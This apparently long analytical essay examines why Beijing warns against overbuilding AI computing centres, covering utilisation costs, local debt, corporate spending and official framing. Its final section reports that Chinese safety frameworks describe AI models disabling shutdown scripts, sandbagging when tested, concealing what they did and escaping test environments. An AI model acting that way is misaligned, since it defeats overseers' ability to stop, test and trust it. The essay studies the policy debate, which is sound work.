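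More recent city plans suggest that the pattern continues. Yicai reported that a research institute there had counted the industries in 291 cities' development plans for 2026 to 2030. The "low-altitude economy" (drones, flying taxis and similar aircraft) appeared in 257 of them, up from 23 in the previous five-year plans. *全国500座智算中心* (Saige Dadao, 2026), from a Chinese business account, puts AI in 119 cities' plans, or about four in ten, which ranked it fourteenth. AI may still be the more expensive industry to copy, because a city that names it often builds a computing centre.

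Some of these centres are in very small places. Dong'e, a county in Shandong province, once planned one for 1.5 billion yuan. According to Saige Dadao, local governments judge such projects by the money invested, the number of racks and the computing power installed. A project can therefore meet the government's measures before it has any customers. The companies that are supposed to rent the chips care about the hours they can use and the price of each task.

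The desire for tax revenue adds to the pressure. Fang and colleagues note that local governments protect and nurture local industries for tax revenue and jobs, and that cities with more similar policies trade less with the rest of the country. Yicai's November editorial applied the same reasoning to computing centres. Sheng and his colleagues doubt that computing centres will bring in much revenue, but a mayor can keep expecting them to until the centre has been open for some years.

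Companies have their own reasons to hurry. In Pekingnology's *Lan Xiaohuan on China's Local Government Competition and Overcapacity*, the economist explains that local leaders change often, so a firm that waits may find that the subsidies have ended or gone to a competitor. Lan adds that local governments may invest in an unsuitable industry because following central policy is politically correct. However, he does not think overinvestment is always harmful.

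Markets normally correct such mistakes when the weakest projects close. There is less evidence that this fails to happen with computing centres than there is on promotion. Sheng and his colleagues write that some centres need continuing subsidies to stay open. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Free Malaysia Today, likewise said that the rush into favoured industries was delaying consolidation, in which stronger firms absorb weaker ones or drive them out. Neither source gives the number of failed centres that local governments have kept open.

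### What idle chips cost

Low utilisation raises the price that a centre must charge to cover its costs. Sheng and his colleagues cite a centre in a western city with about 1,000 chips and running costs of more than 30 million yuan a year. A thousand chips running day and night provide 8.76 million chip-hours a year, where a chip-hour is one chip used for one hour. To cover 30 million yuan, the centre must charge about 11.4 yuan per chip-hour if customers buy 30% of those hours, but only 4.3 yuan if they buy 80%.

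The centre must also recover the price of the chips. The three economists give AI equipment an accounting life of three to five years. Chip prices vary widely, and Guo writes that imported high-end chips cost several times more in China than abroad. The table therefore uses an illustrative round figure of 100,000 yuan per chip, spread evenly over the chip's life. Doubling the price would double the chip-cost rows.

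| Charge needed per chip-hour (yuan) | 30% sold | 80% sold |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | 11.4 | 4.3 |
| Chip cost, five-year life | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| Total, five-year life | 19.0 | 7.1 |
| Chip cost, three-year life | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| Total, three-year life | 24.1 | 9.0 |

Some totals differ by 0.1 because of rounding. The calculation leaves out the extra electricity that busy chips use, so actual running costs would be somewhat higher at 80%. Sheng and his colleagues also do not break down the 30 million yuan, and if it already includes some of the cost of the chips, the totals count that part twice. Neither problem changes the main result. At these figures, the emptier centre needs to charge more than two and a half times as much as the busy one for the same service, and customers have no reason to pay that.

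Guo's figures for real centres of this size show the same split. The best ones sell 60% to 85% of their capacity and make good profits, while most state-owned or western ones sell 25% to 45% and lose money year after year. Good management can sometimes close the gap. *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, describes a centre whose staff did not understand its software. It reports that utilisation rose above 80% after the original supplier's engineers tuned the system. Where that works, training staff saves more money than cancelling the project would.

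Chips also age faster than many investors expect. Ferrario writes that owners expect to recover their money over eight years on average, while customers usually rent for one. Sheng and his colleagues put the useful life of an AI chip at only two to three years and say that some cloud companies spread the cost over six, which hides losses for a time. But Guo writes that some high-end chips still sell for 70% of their original price after five years, probably because they are so scarce in China, though a local government that bought an unpopular brand cannot expect similar resale value.

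Commercial investors have made the same mistakes. Ferrario recounts that Lotus Holdings, China's largest MSG producer, began renting out AI computing in 2025. It reported that its centres were running at almost 90% of capacity and ordered several thousand more chips that December. Several customers then cancelled their contracts, and in July 2026 the new chips were still in their boxes. At Hengrun, an industrial group in Jiangsu province, depreciation of the equipment consumed almost all of the margin from computing in 2025. These cases weaken Yicai's claim that commercial builders allow for such risks, and suggest that stricter rules for officials would not end the waste.

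### From empty centres to debt, falling prices and trade disputes

When several neighbouring governments build for the same customers, most of their centres will be underused. Ferrario cites a report by the state magazine Banyuetan on three centres in one central province whose combined design capacity was six times the expected local demand.

Local debt is the most direct result, as Study Times warned. Ferrario describes a precedent in transport, using an article by Li Xunlei, chief economist at Zhongtai Financial International. Guizhou has almost as many kilometres of motorway as Japan, whose economy is thirteen times larger. In 2021, tolls covered only about half of spending on China's motorways, and most of that spending went on repaying loans and interest. The transport ministry has published no such accounts since. Even a motorway with little traffic can serve drivers for decades, but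 a computing centre may have to replace its chips before it has repaid the loan used to buy them.

Excess capacity also pushes prices down. A centre has already paid for its chips, so renting them out at almost any price above the cost of the extra electricity loses less money than leaving them idle. Nearby centres, including those that had been covering their costs, must then cut their prices too. Guo finds this kind of price war, a small-scale form of involution, among centres with fewer than 500 chips, most of which lose money continuously.

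Economists and officials fear the same process across the economy, with falling prices reducing profits and then wages. Overcapacity in industries such as electric cars had already added to deflationary pressure by August 2025, Fortune reported. China's 4 trillion yuan stimulus during the global financial crisis also led to idle factories and falling producer prices, according to a white paper by METI, Japan's economy ministry. The ministry cites research by the economist Kajitani and others, who found that state guidance funds made companies larger without making them more productive.

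Xi used this reasoning long before AI was the issue, which is good evidence of an economic motive. In October 2015 he told the Party's Central Committee that China now had surplus capacity, so expanding investment to raise growth had limited and diminishing effects. Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's Article on Boosting Demand* (2025) reported that the Party reprinted the remark in December 2025. Producer prices had fallen 2.7% in the first eleven months of 2025.

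But AI spending is probably too small to explain much of China's deflation. The American economist Dean Baker makes this point in *NYT Tells Us China’s Economy is Crashing, Again* (2026), a response to a New York Times article that linked the AI boom to the weak economy. He argues that China suffers from too little demand, the opposite of what would happen if AI had used up too many resources. Large companies were expected to invest 932 billion yuan in AI infrastructure in 2026, about 2% of the country's fixed investment in the first eleven months of 2025. Empty computing centres could ruin a county's finances without noticeably affecting national prices.

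The link to trade disputes is weaker still. According to the Bloomberg report, years of local competition had produced surplus goods that flooded foreign markets and raised tensions with other countries. An idle computing centre can't be exported the way surplus cars can. China's trading partners might eventually object to cheap AI services, but that would depend much more on the leading AI developers than on a county that bought unsuitable chips.

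### Whether the economic motive lowers AI spending

Beijing can warn local governments for economic reasons without China spending less on AI. Rhodium Group estimated that thirteen large companies, including internet groups, telecom operators and AI developers, would spend the 932 billion yuan mentioned above on AI infrastructure in 2026, Radar Digital reported. That was 103% more than in 2025, and Rhodium expected a further 39% increase in 2027. The yearly revenue of Chinese AI models was equal to less than 8% of the investment planned for 2026.

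Local plans have continued. In July 2026, a year after Xi's question, officials in Dongguan announced a 100-billion-yuan computing park for Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong province. They clearly did not take his question as an order to limit their plans. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) also describes a 5-billion-yuan data centre in Jiashan, a little-known county next to Shanghai. Its first phase had opened, and there were plans to double its capacity. Some of these projects may find customers. Jiashan, for example, is close to one of China's largest markets.

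Sheng and his colleagues can answer part of this. They never proposed reducing AI spending as a whole, and say explicitly that the remedy is not to halt the industry. Their target is the share of building that local governments control. Spending by Alibaba or ByteDance could double while cities cancelled dozens of poor projects, and both would fit their advice. With this answer, the economic view can still explain Beijing's motive, but it no longer supports the claim that the warnings restrain Chinese AI overall. It also doesn't settle whether the money saved on local projects goes to better ones.

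A bolder reply is that spending would have grown even faster without the warnings, but the totals don't show which projects officials dropped. The Shatian plan is also less conclusive than its size suggests, because it runs until 2030, most of the money is still unspent, and the announcement came before the October Opinions made officials liable for major losses.

In one recent case, Beijing asked for slower use of AI on economic grounds. On 23 October 2026 the State Council issued guidelines telling local governments to be careful about the "scope, intensity and pace" of AI in industries that employ many people. In *China's AI Jobs Problem*, Farquharson (2026) says that no body of this rank had made such a clear request before, though he adds that the government still strongly favours spreading AI. The concern overlaps with that of Sheng and his colleagues, who fear that workers displaced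 by AI will spend less. But the guidelines deal with how employers use AI, and slower adoption in factories would not necessarily reduce the building of data centres.

Timing also offers some defence of the economic view. Fang and colleagues found that governments often discourage an industry only after earlier support has overheated it, and that the number of new firms takes about two years to fall. If computing follows the same pattern, Xi's question of July 2025 would have its main effect from mid-2027, and the October Opinions would have theirs later.

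## The view that the warnings redirect AI spending without reducing it

A two-year delay would explain why spending was still rising in late 2026. On the redirection view, however, Beijing never wanted total spending to fall.

Suppose three neighbouring cities each want a computing centre with 1,000 chips. Provincial planners refuse all three, and a telecom operator installs 4,000 chips at a national hub with cheap wind power. The refusals restrain each city, but the country ends up with 1,000 more chips than the cities had planned.

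### Who holds this view

Kendra Schaefer's comment about planners who pool scarce chips and stop ill-considered local projects is close to this view. Chinese commentators have been more explicit about growth. In CCTV's *国常会最新部署算力网建设 企业将迎来哪些机遇？* (2026), Zhu Keli, who founded a research institute on the "new economy", says that building computing power is not a contest over the number of racks. He describes the goal as orderly expansion, and wants stricter project approval, energy checks and monitoring so that capital goes where businesses need it.

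Zhu proposes that hubs in the west train large models, which takes a long time but doesn't require quick replies to users, and that centres in eastern cities run finished models for people nearby. Wu Yin, an economist at Southwestern University of Finance and Economics, describes a similar system to CCTV and expects it to bring business to companies that adapt software to Chinese chips or make cooling equipment. Neither suggests that China should spend less.

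Both were explaining a government decision on state television, so their remarks are better evidence of what officials want than of what will happen. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, which comes from outside the official system, argues that state-backed money has entered AI faster than the industry can absorb it, contributing to bubble-like conditions. But it also argues that Beijing used state capital to build up solar power and electric cars. If AI follows that pattern, complaints about waste are a normal stage of the policy and don't mean that Beijing has lost interest in growth.

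### The expansion ordered alongside the warnings

The State Council published AI Plus on 26 August 2025, less than six weeks after People's Daily printed Xi's question. The plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets for the penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) are above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. By 2035, China is supposed to have become an "intelligent society".

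These targets measure use, so a province can contribute to them without owning a computing centre, because its hospitals and factories can rent computing from elsewhere. But use on that scale requires a great deal of computing somewhere in the country, and the State Council also ordered work on AI chips and very large computing clusters.

The programme also contains some economic discipline. The State Council asked for a better national layout of computing and a closer match between supply and demand. In a single item, it called for more public funding and finance for AI and for better risk management of the state capital invested in it. The State Council evidently saw no conflict between spending more and choosing projects more carefully.

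The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 follows the same approach. It provides for building new kinds of infrastructure somewhat ahead of demand and using them intensively and efficiently. Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026) quotes the plan's instructions to create a national integrated computing network and build computing facilities in a coordinated and "orderly" way. The plan gives numbers for some other infrastructure, such as 500,000 base stations for an advanced form of 5G. Its description of the computing network gives none, so there is no national quota for provinces to fill or ceiling for planners to enforce.

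The network is meant to link data centres across the country with fast cables, so that a customer in Shanghai can use chips in Gansu. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who heads Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, told Xinhua that computing should become as convenient to use as electricity. Regions had mostly built data centres for themselves, which left "islands" of computing with different technical standards. The official layout now centres on eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres, plus three areas where planners coordinate computing with power supply. By July 2026 a national monitoring and scheduling platform was connected to about 70% of China's AI computing resources.

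Pooling computing power could in principle reduce the need to build more data centres. A manager at the network's core site in Zhengzhou told Xinhua that moving jobs between centres and away from busy hours had raised utilisation from below 50% to full capacity. If other centres did the same, China could handle twice the work with the chips it already has. But the manager works for the company that runs the site, and the planning agency, the NDRC, is more cautious. Its spokesperson Li Chao says in China.com.cn's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026) that the technology for monitoring and scheduling computing still needs a breakthrough.

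Demand has also grown too fast for pooling to replace construction. In March 2026 Chinese users and companies consumed 140 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) a day, more than a thousand times as many as two years earlier.

In the summer and autumn of 2026, officials added more ways to influence where data centres are built. A renewable-energy plan released on 23 July requires new data centres to be planned together with renewable power projects. DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026) describes this requirement as a first. It favours the windy, sunny west over crowded coastal cities. It could also delay some projects and so temporarily reduce spending, although its stated purpose is to raise the share of green electricity.

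On 11 September Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting on the computing network. As usual, the meeting called for both a rational, orderly layout and development and further building, according to Wallstreetcn's *国常会：进一步完善算力基础设施* (2026), a reprint of Xinhua's report. It also called for market mechanisms to play a larger part.

The same month, Bank of China announced that it and its partners in insurance, investment and leasing would provide at least 300 billion yuan to the computing industry by 2030 and support at least 100 "key" computing centres, according to Economic Information Daily's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026). A state bank that wanted less AI infrastructure would be unlikely to promise this. But by limiting part of the support to key projects, it can still deny a loan to a county's speculative centre.

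The strongest warning, the October 2026 Opinions, made officials liable for major losses but did not interrupt any of this. Two weeks later, the Party's cyberspace commission published a plan that again called for faster construction of the network, according to Yicai's *国家信息化“十五五”规划* (2026). The commission also wanted early research into computing in space.

### The 2 trillion and 4 trillion yuan figures

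Two large figures for China's computing network appeared within two months of each other in 2026. Neither is a budget, so the difference between them is not evidence that a budget doubled.

The 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) figure that Bloomberg reported in June 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, comes from a draft plan. Constantin (2026) adds in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* that the NDRC was leading the work, that government debt would help pay for it, and that the network would link China's scattered sites by 2028. Three agencies had already used the same figure when they presented guidelines for national data infrastructure in January 2025, so the draft may contain little new money.

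On 31 July 2026, NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi cited a forecast that computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) in new direct investment from 2026 to 2030. Xinhua's English report, *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026), says the networks "are expected to receive" this sum. National Business Daily's Chinese report, *国家发改委：机构测算“十五五”时期算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026), is more exact because it includes Jiang's attribution of the estimate to "relevant institutions". Jiang also said that companies make most of the investment in computing, and presented this as an opportunity for private capital.

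| Figure | Period | Status | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | Five years | Draft, reported in June 2026 | A national network of data centres, run mostly by state telecom operators |
| 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) | 2026 to 2030 | Forecast by unnamed institutions, cited by the NDRC in July 2026 | New direct investment in computing networks, mostly by companies |
| 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) | 2026 only | Projection by Rhodium Group, September 2026 | AI infrastructure spending by large companies |

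The larger national figure probably includes much of the smaller one, because a network run by state telecom operators would count as investment in computing networks. Adding the two would therefore probably count much of the same money twice.

The NDRC's forecast of 4 trillion yuan also looks low beside the company figures. It averages 800 billion a year, less than Rhodium expects from companies in 2026 alone. Rhodium's projections for 2026 and 2027 total about 2.2 trillion yuan. If both forecasts covered the same spending, investment would have to drop below 600 billion a year from 2028. They more likely cover different spending, since companies also buy chips and build data centres, including some abroad, that the NDRC may not count as part of the network.

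Even so, the forecast is useful evidence about intentions. An agency that wanted to discourage investment would not advertise 4 trillion yuan of it as an opening for private companies. The NDRC also did not publicly worry that its forecast was too high. In June, Trivium China criticized the 2 trillion yuan as too small, calling it "peanuts" beside American spending and saying that China would need much more to spread AI through its economy.

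### What the companies spent

The 932 billion yuan figure comes from Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published on 17 September 2026. The report confirms the growth rates reported in the press and puts 2027 spending at more than 1.2 trillion yuan ($193 billion).

Rhodium arrived at the total mainly by adding up what the big internet companies and telecom operators have said about their investment plans. Its analysts, Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright, also studied how thirteen companies pay for AI:

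- the internet companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu
- Huawei and the three state telecom operators
- the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax
- the data-centre companies GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei

ByteDance is not on the list, but Rhodium writes that ByteDance's enlarged plan contributed more than any other company's to the increase in 2026. The 932 billion yuan figure therefore almost certainly includes ByteDance, and probably covers a different group from the thirteen companies.

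In December 2025, ByteDance had a preliminary plan to spend 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026, about half of it on advanced chips, according to EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*. By August, the rating agency Moody's reported a plan of up to $70 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. If both figures cover the same year, ByteDance as much as tripled its plan in eight months while Beijing kept warning about excess.

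Alibaba also expanded its spending plans. In February 2025 it had promised to invest 380 billion yuan over three years. Huxiu's *大厂AI竞赛，从技术周期走进资本周期* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the company had spent almost half of this by August 2026. By then its chief executive, Wu Yongming, had dropped the limit and said that spending would far exceed it. Baidu's capital spending nearly tripled in the second quarter, to 11.4 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global (2026).

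In December 2025, a UBS Securities analyst estimated that big Chinese cloud companies put half of the cash from their operations into capital spending, compared with 71% at their American counterparts. Yicai Global's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* reported this as a sign of caution. But in the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba's capital spending was almost three times the 22.95 billion yuan its operations brought in.

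The difference between the two is free cash flow, the money a company has left after paying for its investments. Alibaba's was minus 44.7 billion yuan for the quarter. Rhodium calculates that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Together they made 208 billion yuan of capital investments in those six months, more than observers had expected at the start of the year.

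Tencent's accounts show why one quarter can mislead. Its free cash flow was minus 13.8 billion yuan in the second quarter, but the company said it would have been plus 37.6 billion without advance payments for AI computing. Those payments, about 51 billion yuan, are not included in its capital spending, for which it paid out another 59 billion that quarter. Tencent was therefore in less trouble than the negative cash flow suggests, and it was committing far more money to AI than its capital spending shows.

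Rhodium estimates China's AI build-out at 15% to 20% of the American level, and Moody's expected the six largest American cloud companies to spend about six times as much as their Chinese counterparts in 2026. American plans have since grown. *AI融资热潮的兴起、裂痕与前景* (Yi Huan, 2026) reports that forecasts of 2026 spending by the largest American cloud companies rose from $529 billion at the end of 2025 to $871 billion by early November. The forecast for 2027 was $1.36 trillion. Compared with Rhodium's projections for China, these forecasts imply that the gap would widen from about $730 billion in 2026 to almost $1.2 trillion in 2027, even though Chinese spending would also be growing fast.

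The UBS analyst had put Chinese spending in 2025 at only a tenth of the American total. The estimates cover different companies and kinds of spending, so they do not show that China caught up in 2026.

### Why model revenue doesn't measure profit

According to Rhodium, the annual recurring revenue of Chinese AI models, about $10.7 billion, is less than 8% of the investment planned for 2026. Annual recurring revenue is what customers would pay over a year if their current subscriptions and usage continued. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) uses the comparison as evidence that AI laboratories earn only a fraction of what companies spend. That is true, but it doesn't mean that companies will lose 92% of their investment.

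One problem is timing, since a server bought in 2026 will earn money for several years. If the 932 billion yuan bought equipment with a five-year life, the yearly cost would be about 186 billion yuan, and current model revenue of about 72 billion yuan would equal 39% of that. With a three-year life, the share would be 23%. The calculation leaves out salaries, electricity and equipment from earlier years, so these percentages are not profit margins. It also assumes that revenue stays flat, which is unlikely in an industry growing so quickly.

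The comparison also misses most of the ways AI earns money in China. Many developers let anyone download their models, and Alibaba hopes that people who use its free Qwen models will pay for its cloud. Alibaba's cloud and computing business earned 48.4 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, two-thirds of what all Chinese models would earn in a year at their current rate. Part of that income is unrelated to AI, but the part that comes from AI may not be included in the figure for models.

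Tencent uses AI to improve its choice of advertisements. Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账* (2026), a Chinese account of Rhodium's findings, reports that Tencent's advertising revenue rose 22% in the second quarter, to 43.6 billion yuan, and that the company credited better AI for the increase. Nobody outside Tencent can say how much of the increase would have happened without it.

Better measures of profit are less dramatic but still not reassuring. Alibaba's new AI applications unit had revenue of 3 billion yuan in the second quarter and lost 14 billion, on the company's own adjusted measure. Zhipu's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its services, fell from 41% in 2025 to 26% in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax's fell from 25% to 18%. Alibaba's cloud business made an adjusted profit of 10% of revenue in the same half-year, while Amazon's and Google's made operating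 margins of 39% and 34%. Low prices and free products explain much of the difference, so the price wars that Beijing dislikes do weaken Chinese AI companies.

### Whether rising totals prove the redirection view

If spending doubles in a year, the warnings have not caused a large, visible cut, but they may still have slowed its growth. Rhodium's growth rate implies that companies spent about 459 billion yuan in 2025. Suppose that without the warnings their spending would have risen by 120% in 2026 instead of 103%. It would then have reached about 1,010 billion yuan, so the warnings would have reduced spending by some 78 billion yuan even though it still doubled.

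Expected spending has risen above earlier forecasts, which is rough evidence that the warnings have not held companies back more than analysts had anticipated. Bamboo Works cites a Goldman Sachs estimate from late 2025 that leading Chinese internet companies would invest more than $70 billion in AI in 2026. By August, Moody's expected about $140 billion of capital spending from leading technology companies, a somewhat broader measure. ByteDance also raised its own spending plan.

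This is evidence that the warnings did not strongly restrain the large companies, but analysts made those forecasts after Xi's question and may already have allowed for some effect. Chips also became easier to buy in 2026, as domestic production rose and American export limits eased for a time, which could have hidden a modest effect of the warnings.

Some of the increase in spending is also due to higher prices. BOFIT reports that the value of China's imports of integrated circuits rose 58% in the first seven months of 2026, while the volume rose only about 8%. Memory chips in particular had become much more expensive. A company that doubled its budget could therefore get much less than twice the equipment.

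Computing capacity avoids that problem. China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing in June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, according to Economic Information Daily. The total should include centres owned by local governments as well as those of large companies. But builders decided on much of this capacity a year or more earlier, so it is weak evidence of what the 2026 warnings did.

There is also weak evidence that growth has slowed. The national total was 1,882 exaflops at the end of March 2026, according to the NDRC, as reported in China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026), so capacity grew by about 16% from March to June. If that pace continued for a year, capacity would rise by about 80%, less than half the rate of the previous twelve months. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, and the two totals come from different official events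 whose organisers may have counted differently. The same pace in later quarters would weaken the claim that Beijing has only redirected investment.

The redirection view requires evidence of both fewer local projects and more investment elsewhere. Rhodium's figures provide evidence of more investment elsewhere but not of fewer local projects, because they leave out districts, counties and their financing vehicles.

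Even with evidence that some AI spending fell and other AI spending rose, it would be hard to show that money had moved from one to the other. A county that cancels a computing centre may repair a road with the bond money or borrow less, but it does not give the money to ByteDance. Banks could lend the money to a better project, and Bank of China's promise to support key centres shows how that might happen. Chips can move more directly, because someone else can buy the ones a county does not. But Study Times complained that local companies often bought chips that large developers would not want, so this effect may also be small.

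The literal version of the view, in which Beijing takes money from weak projects and gives it to strong ones, is therefore mostly unproven. There is much better support for a looser version, in which Beijing discourages scattered local building, encourages a national network and leaves the large companies free to invest. Total spending rises because those companies are expanding fast, whether or not any money moves to them from the counties.

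### Whether finance could restrain the companies

Logan Wright of Rhodium told the New York Times that financing constraints would probably be "more decisive" than the chip shortage in limiting Chinese AI in the long run, Stan reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, compared Chinese AI companies to runners on a treadmill that keeps speeding up.

Independent developers are already under pressure. They have few buildings or machines to offer a bank as security, so they depend on investors. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025, and 179 billion yuan from private investors and share sales in the first eight months of 2026. But by 20 November the STAR 50, an index of technology shares listed in Shanghai, had fallen 43% since late July. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company can't afford to train the largest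 models.

The big companies have more room to spend on AI. Alibaba still held 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June, and in August it began selling new shares worth HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) to pay for AI. ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about thirty banks in September. Loans inside China are also cheap. Tencent paid a median rate of 2.8% on its long-term yuan loans, while the largest American cloud companies paid an average of about 4.4% on their long-term bonds. Cytera (2026) suggests in *The AI Financial Fault Line* that China's approach may survive a downturn better than America's.

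The big cloud companies' main weakness is their dependence on Chinese consumers. About 57% of their revenue in 2025 depended on household spending through shopping, entertainment and advertising. Profit at Alibaba's e-commerce business fell 44% in the fiscal year to March 2026, mainly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan, leaving less money for data centres. If Beijing's campaign against "involution" (excessive competition) ended that price war, Alibaba could spend more on AI.

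Smaller builders may run out of money first. More than half of the new computing-centre projects in the first half of 2026 used finance leases, in which a leasing company pays for the equipment and the builder repays it in instalments. One company in Sichuan sold its chips to lessors and rented them back, then went bankrupt, and fifteen licensed leasing companies suffered losses. Such losses give lessors good reason to refuse doubtful projects even without a warning from Xi.

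The state could replace some of the missing money, but it has mostly preferred to fund hardware. Government funds and investment companies have supplied 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers since 2023, while private investors have paid for most model developers. Rhodium expects this preference to continue. A fall in the stock market could therefore hurt DeepSeek or Moonshot even if public investment in computing kept growing.

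Such a slowdown would count as restraint, in the sense used here, only if the central government caused it. A cut to Alibaba's 2027 budget would qualify if state banks had refused the company loans on regulators' instructions, but not if weak returns had made investors unwilling to buy more shares. Xiao Yuanqi's complaint about concentrated AI investment shows that at least one financial regulator has thought about the risk, but in the autumn of 2026 the state banks were still promising the industry more credit.

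## The view that worry about losing control of AI also restrains it

Besides weak returns and local debt, Beijing might want to slow AI because AI systems could escape human control. Some researchers think China's leaders take this risk seriously, and that their worry has begun to affect which models companies release. The claim that this worry restrains AI is easier to defend for model releases than for spending, because a regulator can hold back a model without anyone spending less on AI.

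### What Xi told the Politburo in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, three months before his question about the provinces, Xi chaired a Politburo study session on AI. The Politburo holds these sessions roughly every six weeks to hear an expert on one subject, and the last one on AI was in October 2018. According to the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as opportunities. He called for faster work on AI laws and ethical rules, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, so that AI would be safe, reliable and controllable.

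The safety sentence in the October 2026 Opinions repeats this list almost word for word. Xi had asked for the same systems a year and a half earlier, so the sentence was not a sudden reaction to the more powerful models of 2026. The repetition suggests a settled policy, though officials also repeat stock phrases out of habit.

Most of the summary is about expansion. Xi asked for better chips and basic software, more computing infrastructure, and help for AI through taxes, government purchasing and finance. One of the six paragraphs on his remarks covers risk. He did not ask anyone to develop AI more slowly, and he did not specify the dangers, so he could have meant fraud, job losses, political content or machines that people cannot stop.

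### Official texts that name loss of control

China's regulators had already been more specific in September 2024, when the standards committee TC260 published the country's first AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. The committee wrote that it could not rule out future AI systems acquiring outside resources, copying themselves, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

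Framework 2.0 followed in September 2025. Its preface called recent breakthroughs "beyond expectation" (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). The framework now described a sudden leap in intelligence as a possible start of the takeover scenario, and added "preventing loss of control" to the principles of AI governance.

The framework also proposes remedies for extreme situations, including "circuit breakers" and "one-click control", according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Humans would keep the final decision at critical stages. In a Chinese-language explainer, Professor Hong Yanqing counted the framework's treatment of existential risks among the most important changes.

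Sheehan and Singer think both versions of the framework are aimed mainly at a Chinese audience, although a sceptic could take them for diplomacy because each came with an official English translation. The committee released Framework 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, when it could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly. After releasing the first version, it also took only four months to draft a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out.

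Xi himself took up the subject in 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on China's main AI conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, traces the change. In January, Xi raised loss of control at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. His July speech at the conference was the first time he is known to have mentioned the risk for AI in particular, and he said AI should "always remain under human control". *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), the official English text, lists four questions "posed by our times", the first of which is "How to get along with thinking machines?"

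Two months later TC260 published the third version of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), and presented it as part of the search for answers to these four questions. The committee also adopted Xi's demand for permanent human control. The framework's preface says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development by improving itself, and it calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of that development will exceed human foresight and control.

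The framework also describes behaviour that the industry has reported in existing models:

- After users told them to shut down, some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task.
- Some models noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some models broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

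Concern about censorship or industrial policy does not easily explain these examples. They are the best evidence that at least some Chinese regulators use "loss of control" in roughly the same sense as AI safety researchers.

In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator and other agencies also listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk in guidelines on AI agents. According to the Straits Times, under the guidelines developers must get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should have the last word on its decisions.

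In Framework 3.0, TC260 still calls innovation and development the first priority and asks regulators to leave room for mistakes in new applications. A major state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24* by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that specialises in AI safety.

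### The meanings of "controllable"

Officials use *kekong* ("controllable") to mean at least four things. Arcesati warns that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

At the April 2025 study session, Xi used "controllable" in two senses. He wanted an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software, meaning one that China can supply for itself. Later he asked for AI to be controllable, without explaining what that involved. The first sense is an argument for spending more, because China has to pay for its own chip factories and software. TC260's 2026 framework lists a foreign cut-off of chips and software among the safety risks, so a document about AI safety can also support more investment in AI.

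Rules that make chatbots avoid politics can be expensive for developers, but they are not evidence that Beijing fears an AI takeover. Sheehan and Singer write that political content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described six principal risks of AI. One was a threat to the security of China's political regime, according to Rao (2026) in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. China Media Project (2025) argues that parts of what the Chinese state means by AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

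Officials also worry about what AI does to society. Framework 2.0 covers falling demand for labour and emotional dependence on chatbots. Arcesati cites an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's July speech, that seems to define human control broadly enough to include people's own judgement and power. By that definition, AI could undermine human control while doing exactly what its users ask. The State Council's October 2026 guidelines on AI and jobs do ask for slower adoption in some industries, but for the sake of employment.

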